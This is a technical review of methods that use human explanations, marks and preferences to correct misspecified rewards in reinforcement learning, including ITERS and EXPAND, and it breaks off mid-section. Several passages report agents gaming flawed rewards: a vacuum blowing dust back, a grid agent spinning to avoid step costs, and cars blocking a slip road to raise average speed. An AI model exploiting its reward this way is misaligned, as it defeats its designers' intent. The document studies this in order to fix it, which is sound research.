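# Human explanations of unwanted agent behaviour and their use as training signals

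## What an explanation adds to the judgement that behaviour was bad

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. People can help train the program by watching what it does and judging it. Some methods also collect the reasons for these judgements. A person may name the action that was wrong, point to what in the situation made it wrong, state the rule it broke, or comment in ordinary words. Researchers have looked for ways to train on each of these.

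### Agents, rewards and misspecified rewards

The agent is the program that acts. At each step it receives a state, which describes its current situation, and selects an action, which leads to the next state. A driving agent's state might include the speed and position of its own car and of the nearest others, and its actions might be changing lane, speeding up, slowing down and carrying on. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and part of a trajectory is a segment.

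What the agent learns depends on a reward function, a rule that gives it a number for each step. In the standard formulation, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the number R(s, a) depends on the state s and the action a. The return of a trajectory is the sum

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training looks for the way of choosing actions that has the highest expected return. In this basic setting the reward function is all that defines the task, so a gap in it matters a good deal. If it omits or misweights something the person cares about, the reward is misspecified, and training can produce behaviour that scores well and that nobody wanted. A robot vacuum cleaner with a reward for time spent cleaning may blow dust back into a clean room.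 Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that piled up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. A driving reward that covers speed and collisions and leaves out lane changes makes weaving through traffic free of charge.

People can often easily notice that something has gone wrong, even when writing a complete reward function is hard. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of driving. Few people could write down a full reward for it, but anyone can see that a car going well over acceptable speeds is misbehaving. The judge doesn't have to be good at the task either. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that was trained on people's judgements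 and came to outperform the people who had judged it.

### Why a bare "bad" is ambiguous

Suppose that in ten seconds on a motorway, a driving agent changes lanes three times, speeds up twice and passes close to a van. A person watches the recording and marks it "bad".

The label is the same whether the person objected to the lane changes, the acceleration, the close pass or any combination of them, so there are seven possible sets of objections. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, a limit that *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) stresses for choices between two trajectories. Two further labels can therefore separate at most four possibilities, and separating all seven takes at least three. Three would be enough if somebody could arrange drives that each contained just one of the suspect features.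 This is a low estimate, because it ignores thresholds (perhaps two lane changes would have been fine) and features that are bad only together (perhaps a lane change is fine when there is room).

Drives seldom show one fault at a time. A car that weaves through traffic also tends to speed up and pass close to others, and if the three always occur together, further labels will not show which of them made the drive bad. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that should learn to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison in the training data shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. A learned reward can fit all of those answers by colour alone, and may then favour a small red box over a large blue one.

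The same problem appears in experiments. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features, noise in people's stated preferences and partly observable states can all make it worse. They also found that the error grows when an agent optimises the wrongly learned reward, because its behaviour drifts away from the data the reward was learned from, towards cases where the predicted reward is high but the true reward is low.

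Kaufmann and colleagues describe a trade-off in how much behaviour a person judges at once. Judging a long segment gives the person more context but doesn't show which step led to the judgement (the problem of credit assignment). Step-by-step judgements are easier to learn from but tedious to give. Asking for a reason can avoid this trade-off, because the person can judge the whole segment and then say which part mattered.

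There is decent evidence that a reason can lead an agent to one of several causes that fit the feedback equally well, at least when the reason is reliable. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, had agents pick the odd one out among objects in a simulated room. In training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and another in texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the simplest feature. When the explanations in training mentioned only one feature, agents chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although the reward did not favour it. A program generated these explanations, so they were always correct and consistent, whereas people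 may name the wrong feature or change their minds.

### Three explanations of the same drive

Gajcin and colleagues, whose ITERS method corrects a misspecified reward, distinguish action-based, feature-based and rule-based explanations. All three can apply to the ten seconds on the motorway.

An action explanation names the action or actions that made the behaviour unwanted, such as "it was the lane changes". The learner has to apply the same judgement to other segments with the same steering actions, whatever the speed and traffic.

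A feature explanation, such as "it was the distance to the van", names the property of the situation that mattered. The learner must then apply the judgement to segments in which that distance is similar, whatever manoeuvre led to it.

A rule explanation is a condition that a program can check on new behaviour, such as "more than two lane changes in ten seconds". The learner must treat any behaviour that meets the condition as bad. Gajcin and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts how often a car's speed changes from one step to the next and compares the count with the maximum the user will accept.

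The first two forms, naming an action or a feature, leave open whether one lane change is too many or how close is too close. A rule settles this, but only if the person can supply a number, and someone who simply disliked the drive may not have one in mind. The same complaint can also be expressed in any of the three forms: someone annoyed by lane changes could name the steering action, the car's sideways position (a feature), or a maximum count (a rule). The learner would apply each to a somewhat different set of new cases.

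People can also explain without using any of these forms, either by marking a moment or a region of the image or by writing or talking freely. Marking narrows down the cause without naming it. For free writing or talk, it helps to have a test for what counts as an explanation. Lampinen and colleagues define a language explanation as a string that relates a situation, the agent's behaviour and the structure of the task. In their example, saying that switching on an oven heats it for baking is an explanation, but saying that the oven is silver is not, unless its colour bears on the task. By the same test, "too close to the van" explains the label, but "the van was white" does not.

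### Corrections, demonstrations and preferences

An explanation gives the reason behaviour was bad, but not what the agent should have done instead. A correction supplies that action, such as "stay behind the van until the next lane is clear". In a demonstration, the person performs the task, here by driving the stretch of road. A preference is a choice between two trajectories, with no reason given.

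Demonstrations and preferences make different demands on the person. Some tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate well, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Preferences are useful when even a single step is hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues give the example of simulated bodies with many joints and an unfamiliar shape. Trainers compared clips one to two seconds long, and the amount of feedback needed could be as little as 1% of the number of actions the agent took.

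None of the three removes the ambiguity. If the person corrects the drive by keeping the car in its lane, the corrected version also has a steadier speed and a wider gap to the van. The correction identifies the better drive, but the learner still has to infer which difference made it better.

Outside an experiment, people rarely give these kinds of feedback separately. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot whose owner tells it to walk around the carpet so as not to drip water on it, which is a correction that includes a reason. Another remark, that the robot handled the duster badly and could have broken the glasses, combines a judgement with an explanation. A system that accepts only one kind of feedback has to discard part of such a comment or split it up first.

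### Explanations among other kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers on human feedback to agents and classified the kinds of feedback along nine dimensions. Four of these are enough to classify explanations. Intent is whether the person is trying to evaluate the agent, instruct it or describe something to it. Content level is whether the feedback is about a whole instance of behaviour or a feature of it. The target is either behaviour the person observed or a hypothetical case. Temporal granularity is how much behaviour the feedback covers, from a single step through segments and episodes (complete runs of a task) to the agent's entire behaviour. The table applies these four dimensions to the motorway example.

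| Feedback | Example | Intent | Content level | Target | Usual reach in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "Bad" | Evaluate | Instance | Observed | Segment |
| Preference | "The first drive was better" | Evaluate | Instance | Two observed segments | Segment |
| Correction | "Stay behind the van" | Instruct | Instance | Observed, plus an imagined alternative | Step or segment |
| Demonstration | The person drives the stretch | Instruct | Instance | Hypothetical | Episode |
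| Action or feature explanation | "The lane changes"; "the distance to the van" | Describe | Feature | Observed | Segment |
| Rule explanation | "More than two lane changes in ten seconds" | Describe | Feature | Observed and hypothetical | Entire behaviour |

Metz and colleagues let a feature come from the state or the action, so an action explanation belongs at the feature level. They acknowledge that "descriptive feedback" is a weakly defined term in the literature, and they treat it as a complement to other feedback. That fits explanations well, because "the distance to the van" is of little use to a learner without information about whether the person was complaining.

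The difficulty, shown in the last two columns, is that the person watched one segment, but the resulting rule may apply to everything the agent ever does, including in situations that neither the person nor the agent has encountered.

### Two claims for the evidence to test

The first claim is that explanations reduce the number of judgements a person has to give. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a method called EXPAND, partly to improve data efficiency, and Gajcin and colleagues collect explanations so that users can give feedback less often. An experimenter can test the claim by counting the judgements a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, with and without explanations. But the count alone can overstate the benefit of explanations. Metz and colleagues note that descriptions take more mental effort than simpler responses, and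 ten explained judgements may take a person more time than thirty unexplained ones.

The second claim is that explanations make the learned correction apply in the right places. Hwang and colleagues make a strong version of this claim, writing that short reasons in ordinary language carry "exactly the causal signal the model is missing". Testing it requires situations that separate features that occurred together in training, as with the large blue box beside the small red one. The learner can apply a correction too narrowly or too broadly. A car may stop weaving only on the road where the person complained, or it may learn that all lane changes are bad and stay behind a broken-down lorry.

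An explanation can reduce the number of judgements a learner needs and still put the correction in the wrong places. This happens when the reason leads the learner quickly to the wrong rule.

### Simulated teachers

Much of the evidence on both claims comes from experiments in which a simulated teacher, either a short program or a language model, supplied the labels and explanations rather than a person. In *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for learning from preferences, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain that real people are too slow for quick comparisons of many algorithms, and that nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head. A program can compute its answers at once from a known "true" reward, and the experimenter can then measure how well the agent does on that same reward. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people need an interface, answer with a delay and vary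 in reliability.

The simplest simulated teacher adds up the true reward over each of two segments and always picks the larger total. Lee and colleagues call this unrealistic and offer less perfect versions. One picks segment 1 over segment 2 with probability

exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the totals and β sets how rational the teacher is: at β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the perfect teacher. Another version gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and another puts more weight on the end of the clip. The two learning algorithms that they tested did fairly well with teachers who answered correctly and often poorly with teachers who could be wrong.

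A program with access to the true reward can produce reasons as easily as labels. For example, it can flag every stretch of driving with too many lane changes and give the lane changes as the reason. The ITERS experiments simulated all their feedback this way. Simulated teachers may differ from people, however, and *Preference Transformer* (2023) warns that results with scripted teachers can mislead. The imperfections simulated in *B-Pref* all concern how a teacher answers comparisons, but a teacher who also gives reasons can attach a wrong reason to a correct label.

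## Simulation experiments with named actions, features and rules

A learner has to turn a reason into data before training on it. ITERS (Iterative Reward Shaping), Gajcin and colleagues' method, accepts action, feature and rule explanations and handles them in much the same way, so it is fairly easy to see the effect of choosing one form over another. It suits someone whose reward function may be wrong, either a developer still designing it or a user who wants a system to behave differently. They watch the agent, mark what they dislike and give a reason. ITERS learns a penalty from the marks and reasons, so the person never edits the reward function.

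### The training loop

ITERS first trains one agent fully on the original reward and keeps recordings of it as unmarked examples. Another agent then goes through a series of rounds.

1. The agent trains for k steps (20,000 in the simplest of the three test tasks, 10,000 in the other two).
2. ITERS runs the agent and shows the person the ten episodes that score best on the current reward.
3. The person marks the start and end of a bad segment and can add an explanation.
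4. ITERS makes 10,000 variants of the marked segment. It keeps whatever the explanation names and randomises the rest, which is the augmentation step.
5. A neural network trains on the recordings and on all the variants so far. It learns to predict how many times the person has marked a segment of that kind.
6. ITERS multiplies the network's prediction by a weight λ and puts the result into the reward for the next k steps.

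The rounds continue until the person is satisfied or the number of rounds reaches a preset limit, which was 50 in two tasks and 30 in the third.

Showing the highest-scoring episodes can reveal bad behaviour if the reward is misspecified, because an agent that exploits the flaw will score highly.

The network in step 5 needs inputs of a fixed length, five or seven steps depending on the task. ITERS clips longer segments, pads shorter ones with random states and actions, and gives the network the true length as an extra input. The network learns to predict how many times the person has marked a kind of behaviour, so repeated complaints lead to a larger penalty. To decide whether two segments are of the same kind, ITERS compares only the parts that the explanation names.

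The only examples with a count of zero are recordings of the agent trained on the faulty reward, and these are likely to contain the behaviour the person dislikes. ITERS raises a recording's count from zero when a marked segment matches it, but if the person named a feature, a match requires similar values of that feature. A recording that shows the same fault with different values therefore keeps its zero. The network then trains on some examples of the fault with a count of zero and others with a higher count. Gajcin and colleagues do not measure how much this weakness matters.

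### What stays fixed under each form

For a feature explanation, ITERS keeps the named feature's value at every step of the segment and randomizes everything else. If the feature is continuous, ITERS adds a little noise to it so that similar values also count. In the driving task, this noise had a standard deviation of 0.001.

With an action explanation, the sequence of actions stays the same and the states vary.

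A rule explanation works differently, because the marked segment no longer supplies the fixed part. ITERS generates random trajectories and keeps those that satisfy the rule. The person writes the rule in a simple query language. The limit on speed changes, for instance, becomes

COUNT[v(sₜ) ≠ v(sₜ₋₁)] > c

where v(sₜ) is the car's speed at step t and c is the limit. Under all three forms the recorded length of the segment stays fixed, since it shows how much behaviour the person was judging. The general idea of varying what the person considers irrelevant comes from EXPAND, which does this to single states rather than to whole segments.

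### How far one explanation reaches

A small example shows how much the form can matter. (The count is illustrative and does not come from Gajcin and colleagues.) The road has four lanes, and a segment has five recorded positions. Between consecutive positions, the car either stays in its lane or moves to a neighbouring one, so it has four chances to change lanes.

Let W(k) be the number of routes in which the car changes lane k times in a row without a pause. On four lanes, W(0) to W(4) are 4, 6, 10, 16 and 26. There are C(4, k) ways to choose which of the four moves are the changes, so the total number of lane sequences is

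1×4 + 4×6 + 6×10 + 4×16 + 1×26 = 178.

The last two terms, 64 and 26, are the numbers of sequences with three or four changes, so 90 of the 178 sequences contain more than two changes.

Suppose a person who accepts at most two lane changes sees the car go through lanes 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 and marks the segment as bad. If they name the car's lane as the feature that mattered, ITERS produces 10,000 drives with different speeds and traffic but the same lane sequence, so the explanation covers only one of the 90 bad sequences. If they give the counting rule instead, the 10,000 drives can include all 90, with about 111 examples of each if the sequences are drawn evenly.

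An action explanation falls between the two, though much nearer to the feature. It fixes the manoeuvres (right, left, right, straight on) but not the starting lane, so the same pattern could start in lane 1, 2 or 3. Other patterns span more lanes and can start in only one or two. These counts assume that the lanes in the variants follow from the manoeuvres, which ITERS's randomisation does not guarantee.

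These figures describe the training data before the network generalises from it. A neural network trained on many drives through lanes 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 may well predict a mark for 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 too. It may also predict one for a car that stays in lane 1, because none of the variants separates changing lanes from being in the left half of the road.

A rule's broader coverage isn't always an advantage. If someone objects to weaving only in heavy traffic but gives the plain counting rule, that rule also marks all 90 sequences on an empty road as unwanted.

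### From marks to a penalty

In the formula that Gajcin and colleagues print, the reward at step t is the original reward plus λ times the network's output. The network learns to predict a count, which cannot be negative, and all the values of λ in the experiments are positive. Taken literally, the formula would pay the agent for behaviour that the person had marked. Their text describes the term as a penalty that grows with the number of marks, and the results make sense only on that reading. With the sign written out, the reward is

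rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ) − λNₜ

where R is the original reward and Nₜ is the predicted number of marks for the most recent steps. The printed version is the same thing if the network's output is the count with a minus sign in front.

Their grid-world task shows how the penalty changes the agent's best choice. The agent has to reach a goal on a five-by-five board. It gets 1 point for arriving, loses 1 point for each step forward, and loses nothing for turning on the spot. An agent six squares from the goal would score about −5 by going there and 0 by spinning forever, so it spins. Suppose the person has marked spinning three times and λ is 0.1. Each further step of spinning then loses the agent 0.3 points, and after about twenty steps (ignoring the discount γ) it would have done better to walk to the goal.

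Reward shaping normally adds a term to the reward to speed up learning, and the designer wants the best behaviour to stay the same. ITERS uses shaping to correct a misspecified reward, so its term has to change which behaviour is best. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard safeguard against such changes, which is to construct the term so that it adds up to zero along any path from a state back to itself. The agent then can't collect extra reward by going round in circles. In the grid world, this safeguard would prevent ITERS from correcting the agent's spinning. Four quarter turns bring the agent back to its starting state, so the term would add up to zero over the whole spin and leave it unpenalised. Without the safeguard, there is no general guarantee that shaping will change the best behaviour only where the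 person wanted.

The penalty also depends on several past steps, whereas the agent chooses its action from the current state. In the highway task the state holds positions and speeds, with no record of recent lane changes. In the inventory task the agent knows only its present stock. Neither agent can tell from its state that it has used up its allowance, so neither can follow a policy of "two changes are fine, but not a third". What it can do is change lanes or place orders less often in general. That may be all the person wanted, but it is a blunter correction than the rule they had in mind. (A shield, which blocks a forbidden action outright, could enforce the exact limit if it kept its own count.)

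### Three tasks and a programmed user

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS in three simulated environments. In each, they left something out of the reward and wrote a program that marked the resulting bad behaviour and attached an explanation. As a benchmark, they also trained an agent on the "true" reward, which included the missing part. ITERS had no access to the true reward during training.

| | Grid world | Highway | Inventory |
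|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the reward | A cost for turning | A cost for changing lanes | The cost of deliveries |
| Segments marked as bad | Four turns in a row | More than two lane changes in five steps | More than five orders in seven days |
| Explanation | Action: the four turns | Feature: the car's sideways position | Rule: more than five orders |
| Values of λ | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 |
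| Best value of λ | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rounds | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Average number of marks at the best λ | 3 | 123.33 | 4.34 |

The results for each value of λ are averages over three runs with different random seeds (the starting numbers for a run's random choices). With the best value of λ, the agent matched the standard in all three tasks. In the grid world, it stopped spinning and reached the goal about as well as the agent with the true reward.

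In the highway experiment, the reward combines keeping a safe speed with avoiding other vehicles. The agents with the faulty and the true reward scored almost the same after normalisation, so Gajcin and colleagues plotted the number of lane changes instead. With λ = 2, this number fell to the level of the agent with the true reward. This is good evidence that ITERS suppressed the targeted behaviour, but weaker evidence about the driving as a whole, since a car can change lanes less often and still brake too late.

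When the weight was too small, the original reward dominated. In the grid world, weights of 0.01 and 0.05 did not bring the agent to the standard within 50 rounds, and on the highway neither 0.5 nor 1 was enough. In the inventory task, 0.1 and 0.2 both worked within 30 rounds, though more slowly than 0.5, while 0.01 helped only partly. But the largest weight in the grid world, 0.2, worked more slowly than 0.1. Gajcin and colleagues think that a strong signal can put a large penalty on every action, including good ones. If they are right, the network was predicting marks for behaviour that nobody had objected to, and the weight magnified the error.

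They found these weights by trying several and comparing the resulting agents with the standard. A person with a real misspecified reward has no such standard and would have to judge from the agent's behaviour whether λ was too low or too high.

### What the number of marks measures

Three marks, or just over four, is very little feedback, but the program also had to look at the episodes in which it found nothing to mark. A person in its place would watch up to 500 episodes of the grid world, ten in each of 50 rounds, to give three marks. They could stop sooner if they were satisfied, but they would have to keep watching to find out whether they were.

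These figures also aren't necessarily the smallest that would have worked. On the highway, the program marked every segment in view that broke its limit, or about two and a half a round. In the grid world, it marked at most one a round. A person who marked only the worst stretch of driving each round would have given fewer marks on the highway, and the experiments don't show whether the agent would still have learned.

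These results don't show how much of the difference between the columns came from the form of explanation, because each task had only one form and the task with the feature explanation also had far more ways to go wrong. Features look more demanding than rules and actions, as the lane example would suggest, but Gajcin and colleagues attribute the difference to the highway task: it is the most complex of the three, its states are continuous, and there are many ways of changing lanes too often. A rough count supports them. The grid-world agent can turn in only one direction, so there is exactly one sequence of four turns. In the inventory task, an agent that orders on more than five days out of seven orders on six or all seven, which gives 7 + 1 = 8 patterns of ordering days, ignoring quantities. On a four-lane highway, there are the 90 lane sequences from the example.

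Simple further runs would have separated the two. In the highway task, the program used a counting rule to decide what to mark but passed on only the name of a feature. It could have passed on the rule instead. In the inventory task, the program could have named the specific orders, which would have fixed one week's pattern without stating the limit. The grid world is of little use for this because "these four turns" and "any four turns in a row" describe the same behaviour there.

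A larger gap is that the main text reports no run in which the program marked the same segments but gave no explanation. Gajcin and colleagues explain that they could not compare ITERS with earlier methods because those methods assume that the person's feedback agrees with the environment's reward, whereas ITERS is for cases where the two conflict. That reason doesn't apply to a version of ITERS without explanations. The experiments therefore show that marks and explanations together can correct a faulty reward, but not how much the explanations contributed. In the grid world, where there is only one way of going wrong and it always looks the same, a network might have done quite well with the marks alone.

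The program's explanations were also always correct and consistent. A mistake could do lasting damage in ITERS, because the method turns one explanation into 10,000 examples, keeps them in every later round, and never lowers a count. A person who blamed the car's speed in one round and its lane changes in the next would leave both complaints in the data.

Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge several limits of ITERS. It accepts only a few types of explanation, its simple randomisation can produce unrealistic trajectories, and it needs tasks that divide into episodes. They would like to adjust λ automatically during training and to test in a user study how useful the method is to people.

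### Comparisons with a no-explanation baseline

An older simulation makes the comparison that ITERS lacks, but for a related kind of feedback. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) extends TAMER, a method in which the agent has no reward function. The agent learns to predict the approval or disapproval a person would give to each action, then picks the action with the highest prediction. The extension lets the teacher add a counterfactual to a negative judgement, naming either a better action ("in this state, turning left would have been better") or a state in which the chosen action would have been right.

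The teacher was again a program, an agent that had already learned the task. Each counterfactual gave the learner a second training example with a positive label. A further term in the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) pushed apart the network's internal representations of the bad case and the better case. Karalus and Lindner ran 25 seeds in three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and finding a goal in a grid. They measured how far the agent was from perfect performance throughout training.

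Naming a better action sped up learning compared with plain TAMER, mostly in the early stages. Naming a better state helped less, and in some tasks it did not clearly help. When random answers were mixed into the feedback, naming better actions still beat the baseline, but naming better states did not reliably match it. The paper's explanation is that there are far more states than actions, so a randomly chosen state is further from correct.

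An explanation might help only because it gives the learner more data. To test this, Karalus and Lindner had the program supply correct examples unrelated to the current situation. Learners given counterfactuals did better than learners given these examples. However, the researchers switched off the extra loss term for the unrelated examples, where a contrast would have made no sense, so some of the advantage may have come from that term and some from the relevance of the counterfactuals.

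A better action is also closer to a correction than to an explanation, so the result supports the general idea that feedback tied to a particular mistake helps more than an equal amount of unrelated feedback. It doesn't show how ITERS would have performed without its explanations. Karalus and Lindner did not evaluate the mental effort of producing counterfactuals, and write that definite results will need human trainers.

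### Rules and single-state advice in the same task

The other missing comparison is between forms within one task. Bignold and colleagues made a similar comparison with simulated users, although these users recommended actions and did not explain faults. One user gave advice for a single state at a time, while another put the same knowledge into rules.

In one task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. Bignold and colleagues divided its positions and speeds into 400 states. An adviser who advises on one state at a time may have to give advice hundreds of times. The rule-giving user with full knowledge of the task needed two rules: accelerate right if the car is moving right, and otherwise accelerate left. Bignold and colleagues report that rules improved performance about as much as single-state advice did, with substantially fewer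 interactions. The lane example would lead us to expect this result, and here both forms of advice were tested on the same task.

They chose this task partly because a few rules describe the best solution. Their second task, a simulated car that must drive fast without hitting anything, was harder to put into rules. The simulated user could say "if there is an obstacle on the right, turn left". This advice prevents crashes, but sometimes the car would gain speed by staying close to the wall, so the agent had to learn when to ignore it.

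Bignold and colleagues also tested agents that store advice that may be wrong. They based the accuracy of some simulated users on an earlier trial with people, in which recommended actions were right about 95% of the time. An agent that always followed its stored advice improved quickly in the valley task, then got stuck as the few wrong recommendations accumulated in its memory. Another agent avoided this problem by following stored advice 80% of the time at first and less often as training went on. It also needed an average of 255 interactions in an experiment, compared with 134,590 for an agent that forgot each piece of advice after using it. When they halved the simulated user's accuracy to about 47%, the agent that stored advice did worse than the one that forgot it.

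These recommendations each applied to a single state, and a wrong rule would affect more states. ITERS keeps explanations in a similar way, but their influence doesn't gradually fade, so it is probably at least as vulnerable to mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Repairing a reward without explanations

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) shows that a misspecified reward can be repaired from preferences alone. The method keeps the faulty reward and learns a correction g to add to it, much as ITERS does. Each comparison usually pairs a trajectory from the agent trained on the current reward with one from a reference agent. The reference agent gives the teacher something to compare with and need not be good at the task.

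A preference leaves it unclear whether the learner should raise the reward of the better trajectory or lower that of the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues resolve this by adding two terms to the loss. One keeps g close to zero on pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. The other applies to pairs that it ranks wrongly, and keeps g close to zero on the better trajectory, so that most of the correction falls on the worse one as a penalty. Both terms lose influence as training goes on, in case the assumption behind them is wrong. ITERS has nothing that corresponds to the first term, apart from its initial recordings. A term that explicitly keeps the correction close to zero on acceptable behaviour might have helped with the excessive penalties in the grid world.

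The experiments tested the method with simulated preferences and three seeds in four tasks: pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid world. In the traffic task, the faulty reward was the average speed of the vehicles, and the self-driving cars learned to block the slip road so that no other vehicles could join. By the end of training, the method matched or beat all the baselines in every task. In every task except traffic, it was also significantly better than each baseline at some point. Replacing the method's loss with an ordinary preference loss made training less stable and lowered the agents' scores.

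In 2023 it was reasonable to be impressed that feedback could overcome a contradictory reward at all. But if preferences alone can do this, ITERS has to show that explanations take less of the person's time or put the correction in better places. Either claim needs a direct comparison between explanations and preferences, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not provide because none of their baselines uses explanations.

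No user study of ITERS and no direct successor to it appears to have been published by October 2026. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025), contains user studies, but they tested explanations of an agent's behaviour that were given to people, not explanations that people gave. Her counterfactual explanations ("the agent would have acted differently if…") helped people understand the agent better than an earlier method's did. Explanations of the form "even if…, the agent would have done the same" had no significant effect on understanding, although people rated them highly.

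*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) comes closer to the aim of ITERS, since it deals with recovering a misaligned reward and includes a study with twelve people. There too, the machine gives the explanation to the person. The robot's system names a feature that its reward leaves underspecified, and the person then demonstrates the task. In a task concerning a human, the average value of the named feature was almost the same after an explanation (0.418) as without guidance (0.412), but the standard deviation between participants was much larger after an explanation (0.099 against 0.022). Hearing which feature mattered seems to have led people to change their demonstrations in different ways.

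## Comparisons of training with and without marked image regions and moments

In studies of pointing, a person draws a box around the part of the image that mattered or picks out the moments that decided a judgement. In most of these studies, the experimenters train some agents with these marks and others without them. The ITERS experiments lacked this kind of comparison with agents trained without explanations.

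### Boxes round the relevant objects

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Guan, Verma and colleagues, presents EXPAND, a method for agents that take a game's screen as input. The agent learns from the game's reward, and every few episodes a person watches a recording of its latest play. The person presses one key for a good action and another for a bad one, or skips the moment. They also draw boxes around the objects that matter for the decision, such as a stop sign when a car should brake.

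A box is vaguer than a named feature because a learner given a box round the van on the motorway still has to find out whether the van's distance, speed or colour was the problem.

Boxing every frame by hand would be tedious, so software finds the objects and tracks them. In Enduro, a racing game, it outlines all the cars and lanes, and the trainer deselects the irrelevant ones. Each key press and its boxes apply to every frame shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier.

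### The advantage loss

The agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s. The value is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking that action, and the agent normally picks the action with the highest value. EXPAND compares the judged action with that favourite:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − max_b Q(s, b)

This difference, the advantage, is zero for the agent's current favourite and negative for every other action. If the person marked the action "good", the loss is the gap between it and the favourite, so training closes the gap. If they marked it "bad" and it is the current favourite, the loss is

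Q(s, a) − (max_{b≠a} Q(s, b) − m)

where the margin m is 0.05. Suppose the network values accelerating at 1.00, braking at 0.97 and steering at 0.80, and the trainer marks accelerating as bad. The loss is 1.00 − (0.97 − 0.05) = 0.08.

According to the text, a bad action should end up at least 0.05 below the best alternative. But the printed loss drops to zero as soon as accelerating no longer has the highest Q-value, even if its value is only 0.01 below braking's. Until then, m is a constant added to the loss, so it doesn't affect the gradient. A loss of max(0, Q(s, a) − max_{b≠a} Q(s, b) + m) would do what the text describes.

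### Blurring and the invariance loss

So far the boxes have played no part. EXPAND uses them to make five altered copies of each judged state, in which everything outside the boxes is blurry. For a frame x, the text describes this operation:

φ(x) = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ G(x)

Here M is 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere, G(x) is a blurred version of the whole frame, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The printed formula swaps M and 1 − M, which would blur the marked objects and keep the background sharp. This is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the text and the example picture, where the marked taxi and passenger stay sharp.

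Blurring removes detail without adding anything. A black patch over the background could look like an object, and in the taxi game the destination is a black square.

The copies enter training in two ways. Each one gets the same "good" or "bad" label as the original, with the same advantage loss. The invariance loss then penalises any difference between the network's values for the original state and for its copies:

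L_I = average over copies i and actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(fᵢ(s), a)|

where fᵢ(s) is the i-th blurred copy. This loss covers all the actions, including those that nobody judged. It has a weight of 0.1, against 1 for the advantage loss, and both are added to the usual loss for learning from the game's reward.

### EXPAND with a program as the teacher

Guan and colleagues tested five tasks, with five runs of each: a taxi game on a grid, Pong, Asterix, the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, and Enduro limited to 1,000 steps. The main experiments used no human feedback. Agents that had already learned the games supplied the labels, and hand-written code drew the boxes. In Pong, for instance, the code drew boxes round the ball and both paddles, and in Enduro round the lanes, the player's car and the cars ahead.

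| Method compared with EXPAND | Use of the boxes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DQN-Feedback | None; otherwise the same as EXPAND | EXPAND better in four tasks, level in Montezuma's Revenge |
| DQN-TAMER | None; combines labels and game reward in another way | EXPAND better in all five |
| Ex-AGIL | Learns to predict them and masks the rest of the image | Better than DQN-Feedback in Pong only |
| Attention-Align | Trains the network's attention map to match them | No usable behaviour in any task |
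| Blurring or cropping whole frames | None | No help, and some harm |

DQN-Feedback is the most informative baseline because it differs from EXPAND only in lacking the boxes. Blurring whole frames (last row) did not help, so the benefit came from leaving the boxed regions sharp, not from the extra blurred images themselves.

The paper claims a saving of over 30% in human signals, based on these simulated runs. This reflects a saving in playing time, because the agent received feedback at fixed intervals and so received about a third less of it when it learned in a third less play. EXPAND needed 35% fewer samples to play almost perfectly in the taxi game and Pong. In Enduro it reached a score of 60 after 80,000 steps, compared with 120,000 for DQN-TAMER, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boxes.

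Guan and colleagues also tested each use of the blurred copies alone. The agent did much better than DQN-Feedback with either the invariance loss or the extra labelled copies, and did best with both. Increasing the number of copies per state from five to twelve made little difference.

### EXPAND with people as teachers

In one experiment, three graduate students supplied the labels and boxes for a single game, Enduro. They judged a recording every ten episodes, for about five minutes at a time and at most 30 minutes in total. Guan and colleagues ran each method three times.

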